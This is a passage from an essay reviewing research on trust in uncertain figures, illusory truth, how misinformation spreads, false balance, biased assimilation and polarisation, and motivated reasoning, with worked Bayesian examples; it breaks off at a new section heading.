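Describing uncertainty honestly reduces trust only slightly, and the size of the drop depends on the wording. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read a short text containing an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only that number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 with no caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, from about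 4.6 to 4.2.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Verbal statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Prior attitudes did not change these reactions, even for figures on migration, an issue that divides the British public. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the unemployment rate. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the figure of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

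In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. No form of uncertainty raised trust, so these results offer little support for the hope that being open about uncertainty increases it.

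When a speaker gives a range with a number, listeners are right to trust the number slightly less, because a range of 10 to 34 percent supports any exact figure less strongly than "17 percent" alone seems to. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range harms trust less than a vague caveat does because its precision makes the speaker seem more competent.

In experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When they had to choose between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident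 added "probably". In later experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), adding a confidence interval to a forecast made people at least as likely to choose it over their own in all but one study. An expert can therefore speak confidently about what the research shows, including how wide the range of estimates is.

Scientists may lose more trust by admitting a study's weaknesses than by putting a range around a number. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,034 participants on scientists' intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to admit the limits of what they know. According to The Bradford Era's *Public trust in science may be helped by a little humility* (2024), a scientist who was open about personal limits kept people's trust, but one who described the limitations of a study's methods and results lost some trust, and people believed the results less. The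 effect may also depend on the audience. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) suggests that knowledgeable readers trust scientists whose uncertainty matches the amount those readers will tolerate.

Speakers whose confidence matches the evidence can thus avoid most of the disadvantage. Someone summarising the gun research would lose less trust by giving the range of estimates than by saying that the evidence is uncertain. Audiences' preference for confident speakers works against accuracy mainly when careful speakers hedge in vague words and their opponents do not hedge at all.

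### Why a repeated claim seems truer

People rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the other statements did not rise. In later experiments, participants usually read some statements for another purpose, such as rating how interesting they are, then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements. Each statement is old for some participants and new for others, so differences in content cannot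 explain the effect.

The usual explanation for why repeated claims seem true is fluency. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This does harm because people don't always check a claim against what they already know first.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, tested whether knowing the facts protects people from the effect of repetition. Participants rated the truth of statements, some of which contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. A quiz at the end showed which facts each participant knew. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements even when participants knew the right answer. In a second experiment, a model in which people sometimes rely on fluency (how easily they process a statement) without consulting their knowledge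 fitted the data better than one in which they consult their knowledge first. People who knew a fact still gave the false statement lower ratings overall, but repetition made them less sure that it was false.

The effect of repetition extends to news. *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) found that seeing a false headline once made it seem more accurate later, even when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it or clashed with the reader's politics. Repetition did not make statements as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square" seem more accurate, but a small rise may have gone undetected because nearly everyone gave them the lowest possible rating. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) tested statements across a wide range of plausibility and concluded that repetition increases belief in implausible statements as much as in plausible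 ones.

The effect of repetition on belief weakens with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found that people rated repeated statements 0.68 points truer than new ones on a seven-point scale straight after the first reading, but only 0.14 points truer a month later. Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it can also prevent the effect. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that people who did this did not later rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, provided they had the knowledge to judge them. This remedy does little for contested technical topics, where most listeners lack that knowledge.

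Giving some weight to familiarity makes sense when a claim comes from several independent sources. Ten researchers who reach the same result separately each add evidence, but a campaign that repeats its slogan ten times adds none. People are bad at telling these cases apart. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that people thought an opinion was more common in a group after hearing one member repeat it, even when they knew the same person had voiced it each time.

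Repetition increases belief in both true and false statements, so it helps whichever side has the money or discipline to keep saying the same thing.

### Which claims people pass on

False stories can spread further and faster than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each consisting of an original post and its chain of retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had rated the stories as true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. Automated accounts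 spread true and false news at similar rates, so they did not explain the gap. False stories were more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

False news cascades were larger than true ones, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of the same size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape and speed almost disappeared. The greater depth of false cascades therefore did not show that false news spreads in a different way, as many readers had thought.

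Their result still leaves a difference in size, which a modest difference in how readily people pass a story on can produce. In a simple model where each share prompts R further shares on average, and R is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is 1/(1 − R). A story with R = 0.8 gets 5 shares on average and one with R = 0.9 gets 10, so a small increase in R doubles the expected number of shares.

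Vosoughi and colleagues drew their main sample only from stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine. The sample left out ordinary true news that nobody doubts, so it cannot show that false news in general spreads faster than true news. They did find similar patterns in a second sample of stories that no fact-checking organisation had covered.

Outrage can make a claim more appealing. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,000 tweets, and ran two experiments. Links from unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Outrage encouraged people to share unreliable sources at least as much as trustworthy ones, and people were more willing to share outrageous stories without reading them first.

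A true story can be surprising or infuriating, but someone who invents a story can make it as surprising or infuriating as they like, because they don't have to stick to what a study found. On social media, a preference for novelty and outrage therefore puts accurate claims at a disadvantage, even though it has nothing to do with accuracy. Broadcasters also choose whom the public hears, and they don't always choose well. Philip Tetlock found that the experts the media consulted most were, if anything, worse forecasters.

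### Equal time for unequal evidence

Journalists often try to be fair by giving both sides of a dispute similar space. This works when the evidence is evenly divided, but when the evidence strongly favours one side, it creates false balance, making the question look more open than it is. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural.

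Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two ways for a programme to feature both sides and still convey which side the evidence supports. The programme could invite more guests from the better-supported side, or warn viewers about false balance beforehand. Across three experiments, 887 people read about an invented disease, "dysomeria", and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which a vaccine denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Before and after the discussion, participants rated their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it.

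In the first experiment, with 101 psychology students, the panel had either three advocates of the vaccine and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. One denier always spoke, and in some versions an advocate rebutted the denier's points. The rest of the panel stayed silent. The discussion made participants less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to get it. A rebuttal reduced both effects, though its effect on willingness was only marginally significant.

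Outnumbering the denier made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments, even in the third, where every guest spoke. Perhaps viewers respond to what they hear and pay little attention to how many guests are on each side. The warning, a short general explanation of how a balanced format can mislead, protected viewers whether or not an advocate answered the denier and however much viewers cared about the issue. Broadcasters could add it at almost no cost. Schmid and colleagues caution that the result holds at least for highly educated people such as university students. The disease was also fictional, so participants had no long-held views on it, and they gave their ratings straight after the discussion.

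False balance makes coverage less accurate, and the distortion grows as the evidence becomes more one-sided. A panel with one speaker from each side only slightly misrepresents a question on which researchers split 60 to 40, but it badly misrepresents the question of whether humans evolved, since 98 percent of scientists agree that they did.

Scientists invited to debate a sceptic therefore face a dilemma. In 2014 the science presenter Bill Nye debated the creationist Ken Ham before an online audience of nearly 750,000, and some commentators argued that Nye had hurt his cause by giving Ham a platform. In *To debate or not debate?* (Morin, 2018), 208 American students read part of a real debate about climate change, evolution or genetically modified food. After reading the food debate, students' belief that such food is generally safe rose from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and they became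 more certain that scientists agree on this. The evolution debate made students more certain that scientists accept evolution but did not change their own belief, and the climate debate changed neither.

These gains are weak evidence that debating helps. Morin added a sentence stating the scientific consensus to every transcript. No comparison group read that sentence without the debate, so the sentence alone may have produced the gains. Only three of the fifteen before-and-after comparisons were statistically significant. In the climate debate, the sceptic's opponent was the head of an environmental organisation, not a scientist. Morin also varied whether the sceptic was presented as a politician, a religious figure, a scientist or the president of an organisation, and found no effect, but some of these groups were very small, and one had seven students.

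Schmid and colleagues' experiments give clearer guidance, but only when the programme will go ahead whether or not the scientist takes part. In that case, a scientist who turns up and answers the denier limits the damage. The experiments give no reason to accept if declining would cancel the programme, because the audience would then never hear the denier's claims on it.

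## How prior beliefs change the reading of new evidence

When two people with opposite views read the same study, they often disagree about how good it is. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means rating evidence that fits one's view as stronger than equally good evidence against it. In many accounts, the two readers also end up further apart than they began, which is called belief polarisation. Both ideas became famous through one experiment on the death penalty, but later work has supported biased assimilation much better than polarisation.

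### Two invented studies of the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their views at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents with firm, consistent views.

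Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One method was to follow murder rates over time, and the other was to compare neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side's study had the better design overall. They also varied the order of the studies.

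For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Finally, they rated the study and wrote a short essay explaining their ratings. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
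| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Opponents were not impressed by the study on their own side, but they thought much less of the other one.

After reading two equally good studies with opposite results, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The two studies should have roughly cancelled out, leaving both groups' views about where they started.

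The finding is weak because Lord and his colleagues asked students to judge their own change of mind, and did not compare their views before and after. A student who has just written an essay attacking the other side's study may feel surer without having moved at all. The finding also doesn't match the students' first reactions, since both groups reported moving in the direction of the evidence after reading only the card with the result. After reading the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters reported shifting 0.7 points against capital punishment and opponents 0.9.

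### What later experiments found

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people online, using the same procedure and wording. The ratings were almost the same. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points better done than the other, compared with 3.1 points in the original, and opponents again preferred the other study. The two groups also reported moving further apart, by more than the Stanford students had.

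Guess and Coppock nonetheless reject the 1979 conclusion. Every student in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so the experiment had no control group to show the effect of the evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned other participants to read different numbers of studies on each side. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. For the 183 people with extreme views, the estimates were in the same direction but less certain.

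Guess and Coppock found much the same in experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. The only hint of people moving against the evidence came from those who did not consider gun control important. On one measure, evidence against gun laws made them slightly more favourable to such laws. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons.

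In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) uses results like these to form a general hypothesis that people on opposite sides of a question respond to information by moving in the same direction, and that they still disagree because they started far apart.

Earlier replications are fairly consistent with this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarisation in the attitude changes that people reported. Guess and Coppock say that no replication that measured attitudes before and after people saw the evidence has found polarisation, but that may be slightly too strong. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called genuine polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome". They distinguished people who move from a moderate view to a more extreme one from people who start out neutral and form an opinion. Other researchers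 have reported divergence among people with strong views on subjects ranging from marijuana to the Kennedy assassination.

People reliably rate evidence according to what they already think, but they rarely become more extreme after seeing both sides. Both findings can hold because a reader can give a study a low rating without ignoring it.

### Doubting a study and still learning from it

Suppose A thinks a claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and B thinks it is 10 percent likely. Both read a study that found the claim false. They agree that a study of this kind is 70 percent likely to be sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gives either answer with equal chance, whatever the truth is. Neither reader can tell directly whether this study is sound.

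Out of 1,000 such studies of claims like this one, A would expect the claim to be true in 900. Of those 900 studies, 630 are sound and find the claim true. The other 270 are unsound, and half of them, 135, wrongly find it false. In the remaining 100 studies, the claim is false. The 70 sound ones find it false, and so do 15 of the 30 unsound ones, by chance. B does the same calculation starting from 100 true claims and 900 false ones.

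| Studies that find the claim false | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound study, claim true | 135 | 15 |
| Sound study, claim false | 70 | 630 |
| Unsound study, claim false | 15 | 135 |
| Total | 220 | 780 |
| Chance that the study is sound | 70/220 = 32% | 630/780 = 81% |
| Chance that the claim is true | 135/220 = 61% | 15/780 = 2% |

A and B started with the same opinion of the study's quality, and its result alone led them to opposite verdicts. Both are right given their prior beliefs. Someone whose bathroom scale showed a loss of 20 kilos overnight would be right to suspect the scale.

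Yet both readers become less confident in the claim. A, who rates the study poorly, falls from 90 to 61 percent, and B, who admires it, falls from 10 to 2, so the gap between them narrows from 80 points to 59. If the claim is true, the probability of this result is 0.15, because the study has to be unsound (0.3) and then err (0.5). If the claim is false, the probability is 0.85. By Bayes' rule, both readers multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, 0.15 divided by 0.85, or about 0.18. Their priors affect what they think of the study, but it is equally strong evidence for both of them.

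If a second study of the same kind finds the claim true, the two results cancel, and A returns to 90 percent and B to 10 percent.

Readers go wrong if they treat their verdicts on the studies as new information. Suppose A gives the unwelcome study a 32 percent chance of being sound and the welcome one an 81 percent chance, then weighs the studies again with those figures. A's belief will end at about 98 percent and B's, through the same mistake, at about 2 percent. They have polarised because each used their prior belief twice, first to judge the studies and again to add up the evidence.

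Lord and colleagues made the same distinction. They thought it reasonable to trust a study more when it fits what one has good reason to believe, and to doubt reports of herbal cures for cancer. The mistake, in their view, was to judge evidence by a belief and then use that evidence to strengthen the same belief. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler found that scientists also rate studies partly by their results.

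### When the same evidence should push people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that when two people disagree about a claim but agree on how studies work, the same evidence can never rationally move them in opposite directions. That can happen only if they also disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

A simple example is a half-finished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Both reason correctly from there, but they started with different beliefs about who is playing white. Alice thinks it is Smith and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks it is Jones and concludes that Jones is stronger.

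Jern and colleagues built a similar model of the death penalty experiment, in which the second question is whether most experts believe in deterrence. If the experts are right, each study has a 90 percent chance of pointing to the truth. If they are wrong, their bias distorts research so much that each study is equally likely to point either way. The chance that the first study finds no deterrence and the second finds it is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Conflicting studies are therefore a sign that the experts are wrong.

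Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance that deterrence is real and an 80 percent chance that most experts deny it. When she sees the conflicting studies, she becomes more confident that the experts are wrong, which to her mostly means that deterrence is real, so her belief in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 percent. Bob has the opposite views on both questions, and his belief falls from 20 to 12 percent. A gun owner who thinks that permitless carry cuts crime, and that academics as a group refuse to admit it, is in much the same position as Alice.

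In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Both groups became surer of their original views about whether nuclear power is safe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns and judge a plant by how well it contains them, while opponents may take any breakdown as a sign of danger.

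The models show only that such responses could have been rational. Jern and colleagues say they do not know what the 1979 students assumed about researchers. The theory is also hard to refute, because someone who can choose the hidden assumption afterwards can justify almost any change of mind.

They therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the background beliefs themselves. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, then two contradictory test results, and asked which of two classes of disease the patient had. In one version, the chart made one result so implausible that a careful reasoner would dismiss it and grow more confident in the original diagnosis. When the researchers also pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 percent of people grew more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control version. Without that prompt, the most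 common response was to become less confident. People's reasoning tended in the rational direction overall, but many individuals did not reason that way.

On contested technical topics, the second factor is often trust in whoever produced the evidence. *Rational Irrationality* fits models of the same type to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarisation over climate change.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

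In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly offers another defence of people who hold on to their views, but he rejects dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that because the death penalty deters murder, any evidence against deterrence must be misleading, and so ignores it. The dogmatist's final opinion therefore depends on which evidence came first. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will believe whichever one spoke first. Kelly holds that the order in which people acquire the same evidence should make no difference to what they believe. A and B pass this test, since multiplying the likelihood ratios in either order gives the same answer.

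Unlike the dogmatist, real people tend to pay more attention to unwelcome evidence, and they often find real faults in it. Kelly illustrates this with Cebes, who doubts that souls are immortal and hears Socrates argue that they are. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is a dogmatist. But his doubt may lead him to examine the argument carefully and find a real ambiguity in it. He is then right to reject it, even if he would have missed the ambiguity had he been neutral.

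Scrutiny can also turn up other explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence accepts it as the explanation and looks no further. A doubter looks for another cause and may find a plausible one. If so, the doubter should give deterrence less credit for the difference, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on which rival theories one knows about. The two people have seen the same figures, but they now have different evidence because only the doubter knows of the rival explanation.

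Kelly compares the habit of scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more closely to scientific practice, in which researchers spend far more effort on results their theory does not explain than on results it does. He accepts that the habit still produces a biased sample of evidence, because it exposes the flaws in one side's studies and leaves the other side's unexamined. People who do not know they are doing this can be reasonable in believing what their evidence supports, but those who do know should be less confident in the beliefs this habit has favored.

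In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can know they are examining the evidence unevenly, predict which way it will move them, and still be rational at each step. His argument depends on ambiguous evidence, which a person cannot be sure how to interpret.

His central example is a word puzzle. Haley has a few seconds to search for a word that fits a string of letters with gaps. If a fair coin landed heads, the gaps can be filled to make a word; if it landed tails, they cannot. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she does not, there may be no word or she may have missed it. The table shows how confident in heads she should be under each theory.

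| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian | Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 1/2 | 7/12, about 58% |

On the standard view, Haley has the same evidence whenever she fails to find a word, so her confidence should be the same whether or not there is one, and on average it stays at one half. Dorst thinks she also has some feeling for whether the letters look like a word. That feeling is a little stronger when there is a word, but she cannot be sure how to read it, so on average her confidence in heads rises above one half. After many coins, she will be confident that most of them landed heads, while Thomas, for whom a word means tails, will be confident that most of them landed tails.

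Dorst tested this by having people judge four coins each. People given puzzles like Haley's and people given puzzles like Thomas's ended 16 to 27 points apart in average confidence. People who instead saw marbles drawn from urns, where the strength of the evidence was always clear, diverged much less.

A reader who finds a flaw in a study knows what to make of it, while one who finds none wonders whether they missed something. Examining a study therefore makes readers, on average, more doubtful of it. It also makes sense for them to examine the studies they are best at finding flaws in, which are usually those that oppose their views. Dorst uses this theory to explain how he and an old friend came to disagree about whether guns make people safer, after one went to a liberal university and the other stayed in a conservative town.

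*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard objection that Haley's case is not a real exception to Bayesian reasoning. It argues that a Bayesian should work out the most detailed question Haley can always answer, and update on the answer. If she can only ever be sure whether she found a word, the third column of the table is right, and someone whose confidence rises on average has made an error. The disagreement is about whether rational people can always know what their evidence is. Dorst's proof of long-run polarisation also requires Haley to forget the letters after each puzzle. He defends this by arguing that people cannot remember the details behind all their opinions, which is true of most people's opinions about gun laws.

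Even if Dorst is right, he shows only that examining the two sides unequally can be reasonable, not that it leads to accurate beliefs. He accepts that someone choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally, even though unequal scrutiny looks better at each moment. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed getting people to consider the opposite possibility, which has a better record than telling them to be accurate. Dorst cites experiments in which instructions to be unbiased failed to prevent biased assimilation, while instructions that made people examine both sides did prevent it.

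### Trapped priors

All these theories assume that contrary evidence has some effect unless a person has a reason to interpret it differently. Scott Alexander has proposed a way in which updating could fail altogether. People's perceptions combine what they sense with what they expect. Someone terrified of dogs who meets a friendly Rottweiler may be so frightened that the meeting feels bad, and may remember it as further proof that dogs are dangerous. Alexander calls a belief a trapped prior when it distorts experience so much that no ordinary experience can weaken it. He suspects something similar happens in politics, when people hear even an opponent's moderate remarks as sinister.

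Suppose someone's odds that dogs are dangerous are 9 to 1, and a friendly meeting with a dog is half as likely if dogs are dangerous as if they are not. After a friendly meeting, the odds should fall to 4.5 to 1. But suppose those updated odds determine how threatening the meeting felt, and the person then counts that feeling as new evidence. Multiplying 9 by 4.5 gives odds of 40.5 to 1, so the friendly meeting raises the person's belief from 90 to 98 percent. Someone who starts at odds of 3 to 2 and makes the same mistake goes from 60 to 53 percent. In this example, the friendly meeting increases the fear whenever the starting odds are above 2 to 1. In the polarised version of their case, A and B also used their priors twice.

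The idea fits the treatment of phobias, in which patients often start with something mild, such as a caged puppy across the room, and work up. It remains a conjecture, and Alexander admits he does not know why many small updates would fail to add up over time, as they would for anyone who weighed experience and expectation sensibly.

Evidence on policy questions gives little support to the idea that strong beliefs are often trapped, which predicts that people with extreme views will ignore opposing evidence or move away from it. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, videos arguing for an increase raised the preferred minimum wage among people with extreme positions by $0.71 to $0.96 an hour, depending on the analysis. Videos arguing against an increase lowered it by $0.99 to $1.54. Trapped priors could still matter in heated arguments between political opponents, which may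 be harsher than a few minutes of video.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For a time, political scientists seemed to have evidence that ordinary news readers behave as Alexander's theory predicts. In 2005 and 2006, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read realistic news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, for example about the war in Iraq or stem cell research. Some of the articles included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. Nyhan and Reifler published the results in 2010 and called this a "backfire effect".

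The other three experiments showed no such effect, and Nyhan and Reifler wrote only that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. Journalists described the finding much more broadly. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan describes how people came to cite it as proof that corrections generally do harm, or as the main reason false beliefs last.

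Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) then ran a much larger set of experiments and found no backfire. They went on to work with Nyhan and Reifler on a study of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. Correcting it made people's beliefs more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare. Reviews that pool many experiments find corrections moderately effective, though less so on real political subjects. A tendency to publish only successful experiments may have inflated the average.

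People may accept a correction without changing their opinion. In some of the studies that Nyhan reviews, participants revised their beliefs about the facts but interpreted those facts to suit their side, for instance by changing whom they blamed. A supporter of permitless carry could accept that violent crime rose after the law changed but blame the police.

Even if corrections usually work, false beliefs can last. In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. Part of Nyhan's explanation is that the effects of corrections fade, as most of the persuasion did in the 2026 experiments with chatbots and debaters. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did was back to its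 earlier level.

While the effect of a correction fades, politicians and sympathetic media often keep repeating the false claim, and many of the people who hear it never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Nyhan concedes that it is hard to establish how much each of these causes contributes. On this account, people stay wrong more because false claims keep reaching them than because they refuse to learn. Nyhan puts most hope in discouraging politicians and media from making false claims or tying them to a group's identity.

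## Telling motivated reasoning apart from strong prior beliefs

Readers A and B began 80 points apart on a claim and reached opposite verdicts on the quality of one study. Neither wanted the claim to be true or false, so their different starting beliefs were enough to produce the disagreement. Yet when a gun owner dismisses Parker's study, or a gun-control supporter dismisses Lott's, onlookers usually assume the person is rejecting an unwelcome result.

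The difference between motivated reasoning and strong prior beliefs affects how to change someone's mind. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, consider people who reject scientific reports on climate change. If they do so because they do not want the conclusion to be true, better reports will not help much, and a persuader has to address their motives. If they do so because they distrust climate scientists, the persuader has to find evidence that meets their standards.

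### One reaction, two explanations

Druckman and McGrath call the difficulty the "observational equivalence problem", meaning that motivated reasoning and strong prior beliefs can produce the same observable behaviour. Their example is a climate sceptic who reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and a news article about the "great climate hoax". Someone who wants to remain a sceptic will judge the report weak and the article strong, but so will someone who wants only to be right but distrusts scientists and trusts the news outlet, and both will end with the same belief.

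Strong prior beliefs or trust in particular sources could also explain most of the behaviour that researchers have taken as a sign of motivated reasoning. In one study that Druckman and McGrath review, people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have been avoiding unwelcome news, or they may have picked the outlets they thought most reliable. Another study found that between 2010 and 2014 Democrats came to endorse more action on climate change and Republicans less. Politicians in the two parties had also moved apart, and voters may have trusted those on their own side.

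Even when people move against a message, they may not be engaging in motivated reasoning. In an experiment by Zhou, Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None raised their support, and three lowered it. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests can sensibly conclude that the speaker's advice is bad for the listener, and do the opposite.

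Druckman and McGrath draw too strict a line between motivated reasoning and strong prior beliefs. In their account, people who aim at accuracy judge a piece of evidence without regard to their prior belief on the question. But A and B were right to judge the study's quality partly by whether its result was plausible to them. A low rating for an unwelcome study, the most common measure in this field, therefore does not show that the reader wanted the study to be wrong.

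People who sincerely seek the truth can still form inaccurate beliefs. Druckman and McGrath cite findings that people believe more in climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. A climate conspiracy video made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change.

### A term for the wish

A small addition to Bayes' rule shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition, so each influence on a belief becomes a separate term. The economist Michael Thaler adds one more term for the wish (Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*):

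log new odds = log old odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × m

Here m is how much more the person would like the claim to be true than false, and it is negative if they would prefer it to be false. The Greek letter φ (phi) is the person's susceptibility, meaning how strongly such preferences affect their reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule. If φ is above zero, the person reacts to new information as if it came with extra evidence for the conclusion they prefer.

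Suppose two listeners both think there is a 25 percent chance that permitless carry raises violent crime. Both then hear of a study that found a rise, and both end at 33 percent. The first listener is wary of academics. This listener expects such a study to report a rise 60 percent of the time if the laws raise crime and 40 percent of the time if they do not, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The other listener trusts the study more and gives it a ratio of 3, but would hate the laws to be harmful, and that wish halves the odds. In natural logarithms, their reasoning looks like this:

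| | Wary listener | Wishful listener |
|---|---|---|
| Old odds (1 to 3) | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Evidence | +0.41 | +1.10 |
| Wish | 0 | −0.69 |
| New odds (1 to 2) | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A researcher who asks the listeners for their beliefs before and after the study will get the same two numbers from each. From those numbers, the researcher can tell that evidence and wish together added 0.41, but not how much each added. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) make the general point that nobody can tell whether a person followed Bayes' rule without knowing how that person interpreted the evidence.

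Asking people what they want helps only a little in telling motivated reasoning apart from strong prior beliefs, because people's wishes tend to match their beliefs. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an attempt by Celniker and Ditto to measure wishes and beliefs separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its result and others not. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias in the ratings. But people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or support it because they believe it works, so asking about each does not fully separate their effects.

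An experiment can do better by fixing the evidence term at a known value, or by giving people a new wish at random.

### News that tells a Bayesian nothing

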